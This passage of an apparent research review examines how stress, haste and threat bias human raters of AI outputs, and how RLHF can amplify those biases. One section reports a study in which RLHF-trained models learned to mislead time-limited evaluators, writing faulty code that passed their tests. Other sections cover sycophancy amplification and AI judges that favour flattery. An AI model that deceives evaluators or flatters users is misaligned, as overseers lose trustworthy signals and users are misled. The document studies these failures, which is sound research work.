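Haste can also change what the rater reads. In the earlier example of two answers about mixing medicines, suppose the content of A, including its warning, adds 1.3 to the drift towards A, and the smoother prose of B subtracts 0.3. A careful rater then has a drift of 1 towards A. A rater who skims the opening lines might get only 0.1 from the content but the full 0.3 from the prose, which leaves a drift of 0.2 towards B. The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how much the effects of these kinds of haste differ.

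| Rater | Boundary a | Drift | Head start for B | Chooses A | Score difference inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 towards A | None | 88% | 2.0 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 1 towards A | None | 73% | 1.0 |
| Careful, leans towards B | 1 | 1 towards A | 0.2 | 81% | 1.5 |
| Hurried, leans towards B | 0.5 | 1 towards A | 0.2 | 52% | 0.1 |
| Hurried, judges by fluency | 0.5 | 0.2 towards B | None | 45% | −0.2 |

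In the last row, the reward model learns that the answer without the warning is better, and more labels from the same rater would only confirm it. The fourth row is nearly as bad, but only if the head start stays the same size when the boundary drops. If the head start shrinks in proportion to the boundary, haste does much less damage.

Psychologists developed the model for quick two-way choices in which all the evidence is available from the start. Researchers have since applied it successfully to choices between things people value, but comparing two answers of several hundred words can take minutes, and the evidence arrives in the order the rater reads it. If she reaches her boundary halfway down answer A, she never reads the warning. In that case a low boundary biases her against any answer whose merits come late, even if neither answer had a head start and she has no special taste for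 fluency.

The model also implies that people take longest over close pairs, so response times might help correct labels. But a short response time could mean either that the choice was easy or that the rater was rushing.

### Coping with a deadline

People with a deadline often change how they decide, whereas the drift-diffusion model describes a person who does the same thing for less time. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) studied this change in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, using a computer simulation and two experiments that recorded which pieces of information people looked at and in what order.

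The simulation compared ten ways of choosing among options that differ on several attributes, as flats differ in rent and size. The researchers counted the elementary steps in each method, such as reading a value or comparing two values. The most thorough method, which weighs every attribute of every option and adds up the results, took 160 steps on average. Elimination by aspects took 85 steps. It starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls short on it, and then moves on to the next attribute.

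Payne and colleagues then limited the number of steps each method could take. They measured accuracy on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the thorough method with unlimited time scores 1. With only 50 steps allowed, the thorough method fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem, while elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Elimination by aspects was the most accurate of all ten methods in three of the four types of problem. The thorough method does badly because it examines the options one at a time and may not have reached the last ones when time runs out. A rater who studies answer A closely and then has ten seconds left for B has much the same problem. She would do better to check both answers for the one thing that matters most.

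The researchers tested whether people adapt in this way by giving 16 students 40 choices, each among four gambles with prizes of up to $9.99. Boxes on a screen hid the probabilities and prizes, and each box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it. Half the choices had a 15-second limit, shown by a clock that gradually disappeared. At the end, the researchers played one of each student's chosen gambles for real money. They repeated the experiment with ten other students and a 25-second limit.

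| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Total time looking (seconds) | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Time per look (seconds) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, the students mainly sped up, and they may have concentrated slightly more on the most likely outcome. With 15 seconds, they did both, and they also moved towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time instead of studying each gamble in turn. Payne and colleagues suggest that as time pressure increases, people first speed up, then select what to look at, and change their strategy only if that isn't enough. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups, and the change in strategy was slight. The difference on the main measure of strategy narrowly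 missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The 15-second limit reduced the students' overall accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48, but nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session. This suggests that raters who work with the same timer every day can regain much of the lost accuracy through practice.

However, the students had an advantage that raters lack. The top row of the screen showed the probability of each outcome, so a student could find out what mattered most and then look only at that. Nothing on a rater's screen shows which sentence of an answer contains the dangerous error. If she has to choose what to read, she will probably choose by position or by whatever stands out, which biases her judgment when she is rushed.

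*When time is money* examined opportunity-cost time pressure, in which there may be no deadline but any delay reduces the payoff. People who earn a fixed amount per item are in a similar position. Participants mostly adapted well, but when their goal was to be accurate, their expected payoff was lower than when their goal was to save effort, presumably because they kept deliberating as the payoff shrank. An employer who asks for careful work but pays by the item creates a similar conflict, because a rater who works carefully earns less.

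### Threat and arousal

Perceived threat is an evaluator's sense that something harmful may happen to them, such as lost pay, dismissal or distress from the material. It differs from arousal, a general state of alertness and physical activation that can also come from excitement or caffeine. *Decisions Under Distress* defines threat by how people appraise their situation. People who find a situation demanding but believe they can cope are in a state of challenge and tend to approach it, while people who think the demands exceed their resources are in a state of threat and tend to withdraw. The same ten-minute timer could therefore be a challenge for an experienced rater and a threat for a new one.

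Researchers who pool stress experiments differ on which ones to include. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, tried to exclude experiments that merely aroused people. They accepted an experiment if it used a stressor validated by earlier work, made people perform a demanding task while others judged them, or measured a biological response that arousal alone does not produce, such as a rise in the hormone cortisol. They list a threat of electric shock combined with gruesome pictures among their stressors. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, excluded experiments that threatened people with shocks because they considered the effect to be anxiety, not stress.

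This distinction affects which experiments are relevant to AI evaluators. A rater who fears losing her place on a project is waiting for something bad that may never happen. That is more like waiting for an electric shock than like holding a hand in icy water, a standard way of causing stress in the laboratory.

### Stopping too soon

In the most often cited experiment on threat and incomplete thinking (Keinan, 1987), 101 students solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit, some of them under threat of electric shock. The students under threat were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. Having control over the stressor made no difference. How students scanned the options was also related to how often they got the right answer.

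The students acted as if they were short of time even though they had as much as they wanted. If raters do the same, a frightened rater may settle on an answer before she has read the other one properly, and a longer time limit won't help her. It would also be hard to tell from her response times whether she was afraid, careless or just quick.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to threat by taking in less information and tightening control, which they called the threat-rigidity effect. People fall back on familiar responses, which works if the threat is familiar. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) notes that this can go badly wrong in a new or very large crisis. A rater under threat might therefore stick to a rule of thumb that worked on last month's outputs, such as marking down any refusal, even when it doesn't suit the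 new ones.

The thesis is less well established than its popularity suggests. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work and concluded that researchers have often departed from the theory's assumptions and done little to develop it. They ask for more clarity about which threats produce rigidity.

*No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) reports a direct test of a related idea, that stress makes people rely more on habit. Participants learned new behaviours and then had to act against the habits they had formed. Acute stress affected neither the learning nor the strength of the habits, and individual differences in cortisol made no difference. The experiment concerned simple habits acquired in a laboratory, so it doesn't refute a thesis about how firms behave in a crisis. But even if people under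 threat become rigid, the claim that a particular rater is clicking out of habit because she's afraid needs its own evidence.

### Small harms and some benefits

The meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues is the best overview of how a short period of stress affects thinking. It pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean that stress made performance worse.

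| Ability | Effect of acute stress | Where it might matter in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Holding information in mind (working memory) | −0.20 | Comparing two long answers |
| Switching between rules | −0.30 | Moving between different rating guidelines |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | Looking past confident wording to the content |
| Stopping an automatic response | +0.30 | Not clicking "approve" by reflex |

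These effects are small. With an effect of −0.20, the average stressed person would do about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of an unstressed group. The effect on working memory was −0.30 when people had a lot to remember and close to zero when they had less. Comparing two long answers may demand less memory than the harder tasks, because the rater can look back at both on the screen. The estimate for switching between rules comes from only six studies with 280 participants.

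The improvement in the last row is surprising. Mild stress might help a developer who has approved 200 consecutive permission prompts to stop before approving the next one. This is speculative, because the laboratory tasks involve simple, rapid responses to a signal, while the developer must first notice that something is wrong.

Stress may sometimes improve whole decisions too. Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, randomly assigned sessions of a group experiment to be stressful or calm. In the stressful sessions, participants spoke on camera about their qualifications for a job to a panel of stern evaluators, then did difficult arithmetic. In the calm ones, they read an article aloud and did arithmetic that no one judged. Everyone later took a test of decision skills, such as resisting the influence of how a question is framed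 and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The 61 stressed participants averaged 106 on a scale where the 58 others averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

That is a moderate effect, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.79 standard deviations. Participants took the test after 15 minutes of filler questionnaires, when the panel had left, so a rater whose supervisor is still watching may not get the same benefit. Stress also made the scores more variable, so it probably helped some people much more than others.

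Stress was also associated with better performance in police officers. *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?* describes an experiment that put officers under stress and then had them decide quickly, in a simulation, whether to shoot armed and unarmed targets. Officers whose cortisol rose more made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and officers who respond strongly to stress may differ in other ways.

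Still, it fits a common theory, which Shields and colleagues discuss in their meta-analysis, that stress directs attention to whatever is causing it. The officers' task was to judge a threat. A rater who is worried about her contract is stressed by something unrelated to the text, so the same mechanism should make her worse at reading it. When someone rates graphic material, the item itself causes the distress, so that rater might become better at noticing violence but worse at judging the rest of the answer.

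### What is the safe choice?

If stress changes which of two options people favour, it could bias labels in one direction instead of just adding noise. The research on this is muddled. Forbes and colleagues studied delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A stressed rater, for example, might want to finish the item and get paid. An earlier meta-analysis had reported that stress made people considerably more impatient, but only a minority of its 16 studies had put people under stress. Others used questionnaires about stress in people's lives, and stressed people may be impatient for reasons other than stress.

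Forbes and colleagues pooled only experiments that induced stress, of which they found 11. The combined effect was −0.18 standard deviations (interval −0.57 to 0.20), which would mean slightly more patience under stress. They conclude that there was no effect. The interval allows a moderate shift towards patience or a small one towards impatience, but rules out the large increase in impatience that the earlier work suggested.

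Results on how stress affects risk-taking conflict. *How virtual urban green spaces influence stress and risk-taking* mentions a large meta-analysis in which acute stress led to riskier decisions, along with studies that found this only in men, found no effect, or found the opposite. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people chose a gamble over a certain gain less often after stress. The paper suggests that the certain gain took less effort to evaluate, so the result may be as much about effort as about risk. Fear and anxiety seem to reduce risk-taking more consistently. A pooled analysis of 68 samples with 9,544 participants found a correlation of 0.22, though the effects varied a lot.

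Even a reliable finding that fear makes people cautious wouldn't establish the direction of an evaluator's bias, because that depends on which mistake the evaluator will be held responsible for. Suppose a miss would harm the user far more than a false alarm, but the reviewer's employer complains about every needless rejection and rarely finds out about a miss. If the two mistakes are about equally bad for her personally, she has reason to raise her criterion for rejecting an action. If 2% of actions are bad, that could reduce the share of them that the baseline reviewer catches from 84% to 17%. Approving is the cautious choice for her, so making her more afraid of her employer would make the oversight worse.

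Raters who compare answers can face a similar incentive. If a platform removes raters who often disagree with the majority, it is safest to pick the answer that others will probably pick. A rater who fears removal might then withhold an unusual but correct judgment, which would make her labels look more reliable.

### The conditions raters work under

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk bring together reports by journalists and researchers on annotation work. The reports describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, precarious contracts, little mental health support and pressure to keep working while distressed. Most of this evidence concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and people who label material for AI safety. Much less of it concerns raters who compare the answers of AI systems.

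Some features of the business probably affect both kinds of work. Large AI companies often hire raters through outside vendors. Reports describe vendors that charge far more for the work than the workers receive, and annotation platforms with tens of thousands of workers. Low pay makes losing an hour's pay more serious, and an insecure contract makes any warning from a supervisor more alarming. People who work for the same vendor may also face the same deadline or hear the same layoff rumour in a given week, so their errors may not be independent.

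These reports show what working conditions are like, but not that the conditions changed any labels. The experiments give a rough idea of what to expect from particular working arrangements.

Pay per item is the clearest case of time pressure. A rater who is paid the same for a right or wrong label earns more per hour the lower she sets her decision boundary. In the drift-diffusion example, lowering the boundary from a = 1 to a = 0.5 would more than triple her output if reading took no time. With pay per item alone, she would earn the most by not looking at the answers at all. Quality checks limit how low she can set the boundary by threatening her with the loss of pay or work. Combining pay per item with quality checks therefore replaces some of the time pressure with perceived threat.

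A timer creates less pressure in one way, since it doesn't reward the rater for finishing early. But one limit has to fit items of very different lengths. Ten minutes may be plenty for two short replies but far too little for two pages of code. Haste would then mostly affect the ratings of the longest answers, where the rater has the most to skip.

Monitoring resembles the methods researchers use to cause stress. The meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues treats a difficult task under other people's judgment as enough to provoke a stress response, and a rater whose supervisor tracks her speed and error rate is in roughly that situation. Her response may depend on what she thinks the monitoring is for. She might feel challenged if she expects useful feedback, but she is more likely to feel threatened if she has seen colleagues disappear from a project after a bad week.

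According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, distressing material can affect preference raters in two ways. Workers may rotate between safety labelling and preference ranking and carry strain from one task into the other, or the preference work may itself include prompts about self-harm, abuse or violence. Red-teamers may face even more of this material. Public sources rarely say how many people do both tasks, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much rotation matters. The second explanation is more plausible because people do ask AI systems for help in a crisis, and someone has to judge the replies.

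The experiments differ from this work most in how long the stress lasts. Almost all of them study acute stress, caused by a single event that is over in minutes or hours. That is a fair model of a rater who has just received a warning or read a description of child abuse, but not of someone who has worried for six months about whether there will be any tasks tomorrow. Shields, Lam and colleagues doubt that the benefits they found extend to chronic stress, which earlier work had linked to worse decisions. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to months of insecurity, so there is the least experimental evidence on the form of stress that raters may face most often.

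## How an evaluator's state could pass into a trained model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that strain on an evaluator is more than a local quality problem, because its effects can spread from that person's labels through the reward model and into the language model. Their argument is a calculation with assumed numbers. The steps are mostly sound, so the main doubt is about the numbers.

### From mixed labels to a shifted score

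Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk extend the Bradley–Terry formula by letting each answer's score vary with the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = sigmoid(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

In the earlier example of two answers about mixing medicines, suppose that A, which includes the warning, scores 1 higher than B for a rested rater and 0.2 lower for an exhausted one. Rested raters then pick A 73% of the time and exhausted raters 45%. The dataset doesn't record who was exhausted, so the reward model is fitted to both groups' labels together. If exhausted raters supply a fifth of the labels, A wins 67.5% of the comparisons and the reward model learns a score difference of 0.73, which is wrong for both groups.

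A simpler version of the model is enough to follow the bias through training. Let p be the share of unaffected raters who prefer a given answer, f the fraction of labels that come from affected raters, and δ (delta) the difference that their state makes to that share. Then

observed share = p + fδ

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. If unaffected raters are evenly split on a pair, affected raters choose the favoured answer 65% of the time, and the overall share is 53%. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the shift, because it is a systematic bias. It would disappear only if strain pushed raters in different directions and δ averaged zero.

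If the reward model fits a pair of answers perfectly, an even split gives a score difference of 0, and a 53% share for one answer gives ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The same three-point shift has a larger effect on a lopsided pair, where moving from 90% to 93% adds 0.39. But a real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once, and it can carry the shift over to new answers only if the shift is associated with some feature of the text, such as an apologetic opening or a short reply.

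### What training does to a small advantage

An advantage of 0.12 is tiny, but the last stage of training can enlarge it. How much depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the usual form of the quantity that the developer maximises:

average score − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model comes to favour answers that it used to give rarely. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a given amount of drift costs. The model that strikes the best balance follows a simple rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

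new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/λ)

An extra 0.12 in score therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, that is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If the two answers would otherwise be equally likely, the model gives the favoured one 77% of the time. Going from 50% to 77% raises the average score by 0.032 and the penalty by 0.015. Going on to 92% would raise the score by a further 0.018 but the penalty by a further 0.026, so the ideal model stops at 77%.

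| Penalty weight λ | Odds of the favoured answer multiplied by | Its share, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.01 | about 160,000 | almost 100% |

With λ = 1 the model reproduces the raters' 53% split, and with a smaller λ it exaggerates the split. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give no value for λ, so the 0.1 is an assumption too. It is fairly cautious, since documentation from the AI company Thinking Machines describes 0.05 as moderate and 0.1 or more as strong, and Lambert reports a fixed 0.05 in one current codebase. However, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between projects, and real training may stop well short of the ideal model. Many recent training recipes drop the penalty, but often because they reward the model for passing automatic checks, which a tired rater cannot bias.

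Training also magnifies real differences in quality. At λ = 0.1, a real difference of 1 in score multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 22,000, so a bias of 0.12 can't make the model prefer a clearly worse answer, but it can affect which answer the model prefers when unaffected raters consider them about equally good. The bias would therefore probably change a model's tone or length before it changed the facts.

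The assumed δ of 0.15 also looks large compared with the best field evidence on tiredness. Late in a shift, the Swedish nurses' odds of giving their habitual rating could have risen by at most about 20%. That would move an even split to 54.5%, which makes δ about 0.045. If a fifth of the labels were affected, the odds in the trained model would rise by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 3.3. This is only a rough check, because the nurses were tired rather than distressed and weren't comparing texts.

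The amplification has better support than the numbers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a different bias, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They prove that training makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(score/λ) than correcting ones. A few pairs in which raters strongly prefer the correction can therefore outweigh a slight preference for agreement in most pairs. Training also can't amplify agreement in a model that never agrees with the mistake to begin with.

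They then took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more sycophancy as the number of candidates grew, and on the rest it produced less. A bias in the scores can therefore change a model's behaviour in the predicted direction, although the experiment doesn't link this bias to the raters' state.

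### Why more labels would not wash it out

A few exhausted raters can matter even among hundreds of thousands of labels. A larger dataset reduces their influence only if their share of the labels, f, shrinks as the dataset grows, for example because the company hires more raters under better conditions. A later round of training with different raters may also dilute the effect.

Majority voting doesn't remove the shift and can make it slightly larger. If five raters judge each pair, each with an independent 53% chance of choosing the favoured answer, and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the favoured answer wins 55.6% of the time. Checking the reward model against labels set aside for testing won't reveal the problem if the same raters produced those labels, because the model will correctly predict their biased choices.

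The bias also persists in Shapira and colleagues' theoretical analysis, which assumes unlimited data throughout. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the general problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not available to the reward model. One of their examples is a preference that depends on the day of the week. They proved that, even with unlimited data, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others.

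The Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. If 60% of the labels come from tired raters who slightly prefer the short answer about medicines, and 40% come from rested raters who think that leaving out the warning is dangerous, the reward model will rank the short answer first. This can happen even when tired raters are a minority, if the rested raters disagree among themselves.

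A separate problem is that the errors of raters at the same vendor may not be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the cost with the design effect, a formula from survey statistics:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between raters in the same cluster, from 0 if they are no more alike than raters from different clusters to 1 if they always agree. If 1,000 raters each give one label, and they fall into clusters of 200 with ρ = 0.1, then D is 20.9. The 1,000 labels carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

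The correlation leaves the average shift at three points but makes any estimate less certain. With 1,000 independent labels, chance typically moves an even split by about 1.6 points in either direction. With 48 independent labels, it moves the split by about 7 points. A developer looking for a three-point shift would probably miss it. The developer also trains on only one dataset, which could be several points off in either direction because of what happened at one vendor that month.

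Adding raters from the same places barely raises the effective number of labels. Ten times as many raters in the same five clusters would raise it from 48 to 50, while spreading the original 1,000 over 50 clusters of 20 would raise it to 345. The cluster size and the correlation are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that no one has directly measured the correlation among raters of AI outputs.

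### A preference for reassurance

This arithmetic does not predict which answers a strained rater would favour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained distress come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without reservation, mirror the user's emotion and dwell on it before suggesting anything practical. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

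A rater might compare two replies to a user who writes that her brother has died and she can't sleep. One reply spends most of its length on her grief. The other offers condolences in a sentence, then suggests a grief counsellor and some ways of getting to sleep. According to the hypothesis, a rater who has spent weeks on distressing material will choose replies like the first more often than she did when she started the work.

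Their reasoning draws on two areas of psychology. People use their own feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging, so a reply that comforts the rater may seem better to her. Attachment theory, which deals with close emotional bonds, holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety. But the opposite effect seems about as plausible. A rater who has read about suicide all morning may be numb, or may prefer a reply that gets to the point.

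Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and contrast most of them with a model that its developer has simply trained to be warm.

| Prediction | Expected from general training for warmth |
|---|---|
| Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing material | Stable preferences |
| The style appears mainly on prompts about trauma, loneliness or loss | Similar warmth on every kind of prompt |
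| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Not specified |
| Affected models validate far more than they redirect the user to help | A balance of the two |
| Affected models engage with borderline messages, such as those about suicidal thoughts, instead of refusing | More refusals, in stock phrases |

The contrast is a weak test because a developer who trained a model for tact could also produce the second and fourth patterns. Few developers would want a model to be as warm to someone asking for the boiling point of water as to someone in mourning. Only the first prediction concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Those records could still mislead if the raters with the most exposure were also given different tasks from the others.

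Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several other explanations for emotionally intense models. A company may want users to feel attached, a voice interface may make the same words more moving, and instructions given to a model after training may change its style. Users may also attribute feelings to a model no matter what it writes.

Raters may prefer reassuring replies even when they are not under strain. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour the reply that feels more supportive or saves the user's face, or may share the user's mistaken belief. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF Book course attributes OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 to this kind of problem, in which preference data give too much weight to supportive and confident answers. A gushing chatbot is therefore very weak evidence that its raters were distressed. There is no direct evidence for the hypothesis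 yet.

### Training a model to satisfy hurried evaluators

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested part of this chain with people, using time limits instead of distress. It examined whether training for approval makes a model better or just more convincing. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

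The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering for the first task and 10 students who knew Python for the second. They sampled 250 questions per task and compared evaluations of the model's outputs from before and after its training, without telling the evaluators which version they were seeing. They paid evaluators more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues did not use the evaluators' own verdicts in training. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on judgments that other people had made without a time limit, and another on the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward to imitate a quick human check, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

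| | Reading, reward from untimed judgments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more accurate. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the earlier version's faulty programs typically failed the first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

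Those times are close to the ten-minute limit, and evaluators in the reading task used their full three minutes, so the limits probably constrained them. But everyone doing a given task had the same limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise from 31.3% to 45.7% was due to time pressure, or whether an hour per program would have prevented it. It also didn't measure tiredness or stress.

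The reading results have a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage the questions were about. The language model saw only the beginning of it, and in about 86–88% of cases that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the model could only learn to make its answers sound right.

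Chandna and colleagues reran the training with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes, using the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests the missing text accounted for most of the difference. They found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short too, but they didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The rise in error on programming is therefore less certain than before, though it hasn't been refuted.

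Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators don't have time to check everything. This defence has some merit, since a reward model that reads the argument but not the passage resembles a rater too hurried to open the source, and training against it rewarded persuasion over accuracy. But the language model was also missing most of the passage, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the reward model's limited view alone. A better experiment would collect labels from raters with short and long time limits, train one model on each set, and have rested experts evaluate both.

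### Whose state should set the standard?

Researchers who compare strained raters with rested ones may be wrong to assume that the rested ones are right, because many people who use AI systems are themselves tired, rushed or upset. Someone who asks about two medicines at three in the morning may find a long answer useless, and a rested rater with plenty of time might not realise this. If the aim is to satisfy users, labels from tired people could even be more representative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whose preferences, and in what state, define what an AI system should do.

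A tired rater is still a poor stand-in for a tired user, because the rater wants to finish the comparison, while the user, who will actually take the medicines, would want to know about a dangerous interaction however tired she is. The user might need the warning in the first sentence, but there is no reason to expect a rater who is skimming for the shorter answer to choose the one that puts it there.

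Users' immediate preferences are not a safe standard either. Chandna and colleagues criticise the experiment but accept that optimising for users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. A grieving user may prefer unlimited reassurance tonight but wish next month that the model had suggested a counsellor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite studies that associate heavy chatbot use with greater loneliness, but leave open whether the style of the replies is a factor.

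The best standard probably depends on what is being judged. People with enough time and rest should decide whether an answer is true or safe, since being tired doesn't change the facts about a drug. Tired people are better judges of whether an answer is clear enough to use at three in the morning, preferably by showing whether they can act on it correctly. Developers who combine both judgments in one preference label, without knowing the raters' state, get an average whose weighting they didn't choose.

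### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers. An AI judge may have learned from tired raters, even though it doesn't get tired itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that their argument applies to any source of labels with a consistent bias. For example, the developers of Tulu 3, a family of public language models, used preference ratings from GPT-4o. Any bias that GPT-4o had picked up from its own raters could have passed to the Tulu 3 models, which those raters never saw.

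AI judges may also have stronger biases than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as flattery or vagueness, and asked people and models to choose between the versions. Three commercial models preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models were much closer to the human rate on flattery, but across five features their choices correlated at +0.36 with the exaggerated feature, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

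Inheritance alone doesn't easily explain why a judge favors flattery more than people do, unless its raters were unusual or its own training amplified a smaller preference. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. If a rater's state did contribute, it would be much harder to find in the judge than in the original labels. An analyst can compare a tired rater's choices in the first hour with those in the fifth, which may differ, but a judge trained on her labels has the same bias at every hour.

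## What labelling records show

A few public preference datasets record who made each label and when, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of how labellers' choices change the longer they work. The best evidence of such change comes from people who rate search results, but it's unclear how much of it is due to fatigue.

### Public preference data

LMSYS (2023), the group behind Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with users' votes. Each vote has a timestamp and an anonymised user ID, so an analyst could put one person's votes in order. But the voters are volunteers who write their own questions and can leave when they get bored, so they may not be much like an employee near the end of a shift.

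A later release by LMArena (2025) covers 140,000 conversations and numbers the votes within each session (one continuous conversation). About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but the highest number is 118. When LMArena included votes after the first, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

Voters' choices may change during a session for reasons other than fatigue. After each vote, the site passes the winning answer to the next two models as part of the conversation, so later votes also judge a different task. When LMArena looked only at cases where the previous winner was another Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less between the first vote and the second. People who stay for a tenth vote may also differ from those who leave after one. The fields LMArena lists identify the session but not the voter, so nobody can use them to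 follow a person from one session to the next.

In the preference study *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers plotted the time per pair to look for fatigue. The median was 5.2 minutes, which implies about five hours of work for a typical annotator. One annotator was suspiciously fast, but the researchers kept that person's data, partly because the pace stayed steady. The steady pace is some evidence that the annotator did not rush more as the work went on, but a person can read less carefully without reading faster.

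In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items from a helpfulness dataset and 100 from a harmlessness dataset. The interface recorded the timing, and a judgment took just under a minute on average. The published figures are averages, so they don't show whether the timing changed over a session. They also exclude idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, which makes sense for measuring effort, but those pauses might have shown when evaluators' attention wandered.

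*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to estimate how strongly a rater preferred an answer, assuming that raters choose faster when their preference is stronger. It compares times only within one annotator's work and between texts of similar length. Even so, the signal was weak and came largely from text length. If raters speed up during a session, their later choices will also look more decisive than they are, unless the comparison accounts for position in the session.

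### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency, whatever its cause, so they didn't need session times. They searched two datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had scored on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, where people score AI replies, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, 36% of 673 pairs were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to much the same request in more technical language.

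Ghafouri and colleagues then compared annotators in PluriHarms and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the two halves supplied similar numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13 points as the effect of filtering.

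Either figure could matter a lot to a developer who uses these judgments to decide what a model should refuse. But the comparison is between different people, so it can't show that anyone became more lenient as they got tired. Some of the gap may also come from how annotators use the scale, since one who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 has less room to contradict herself than one who uses the middle.

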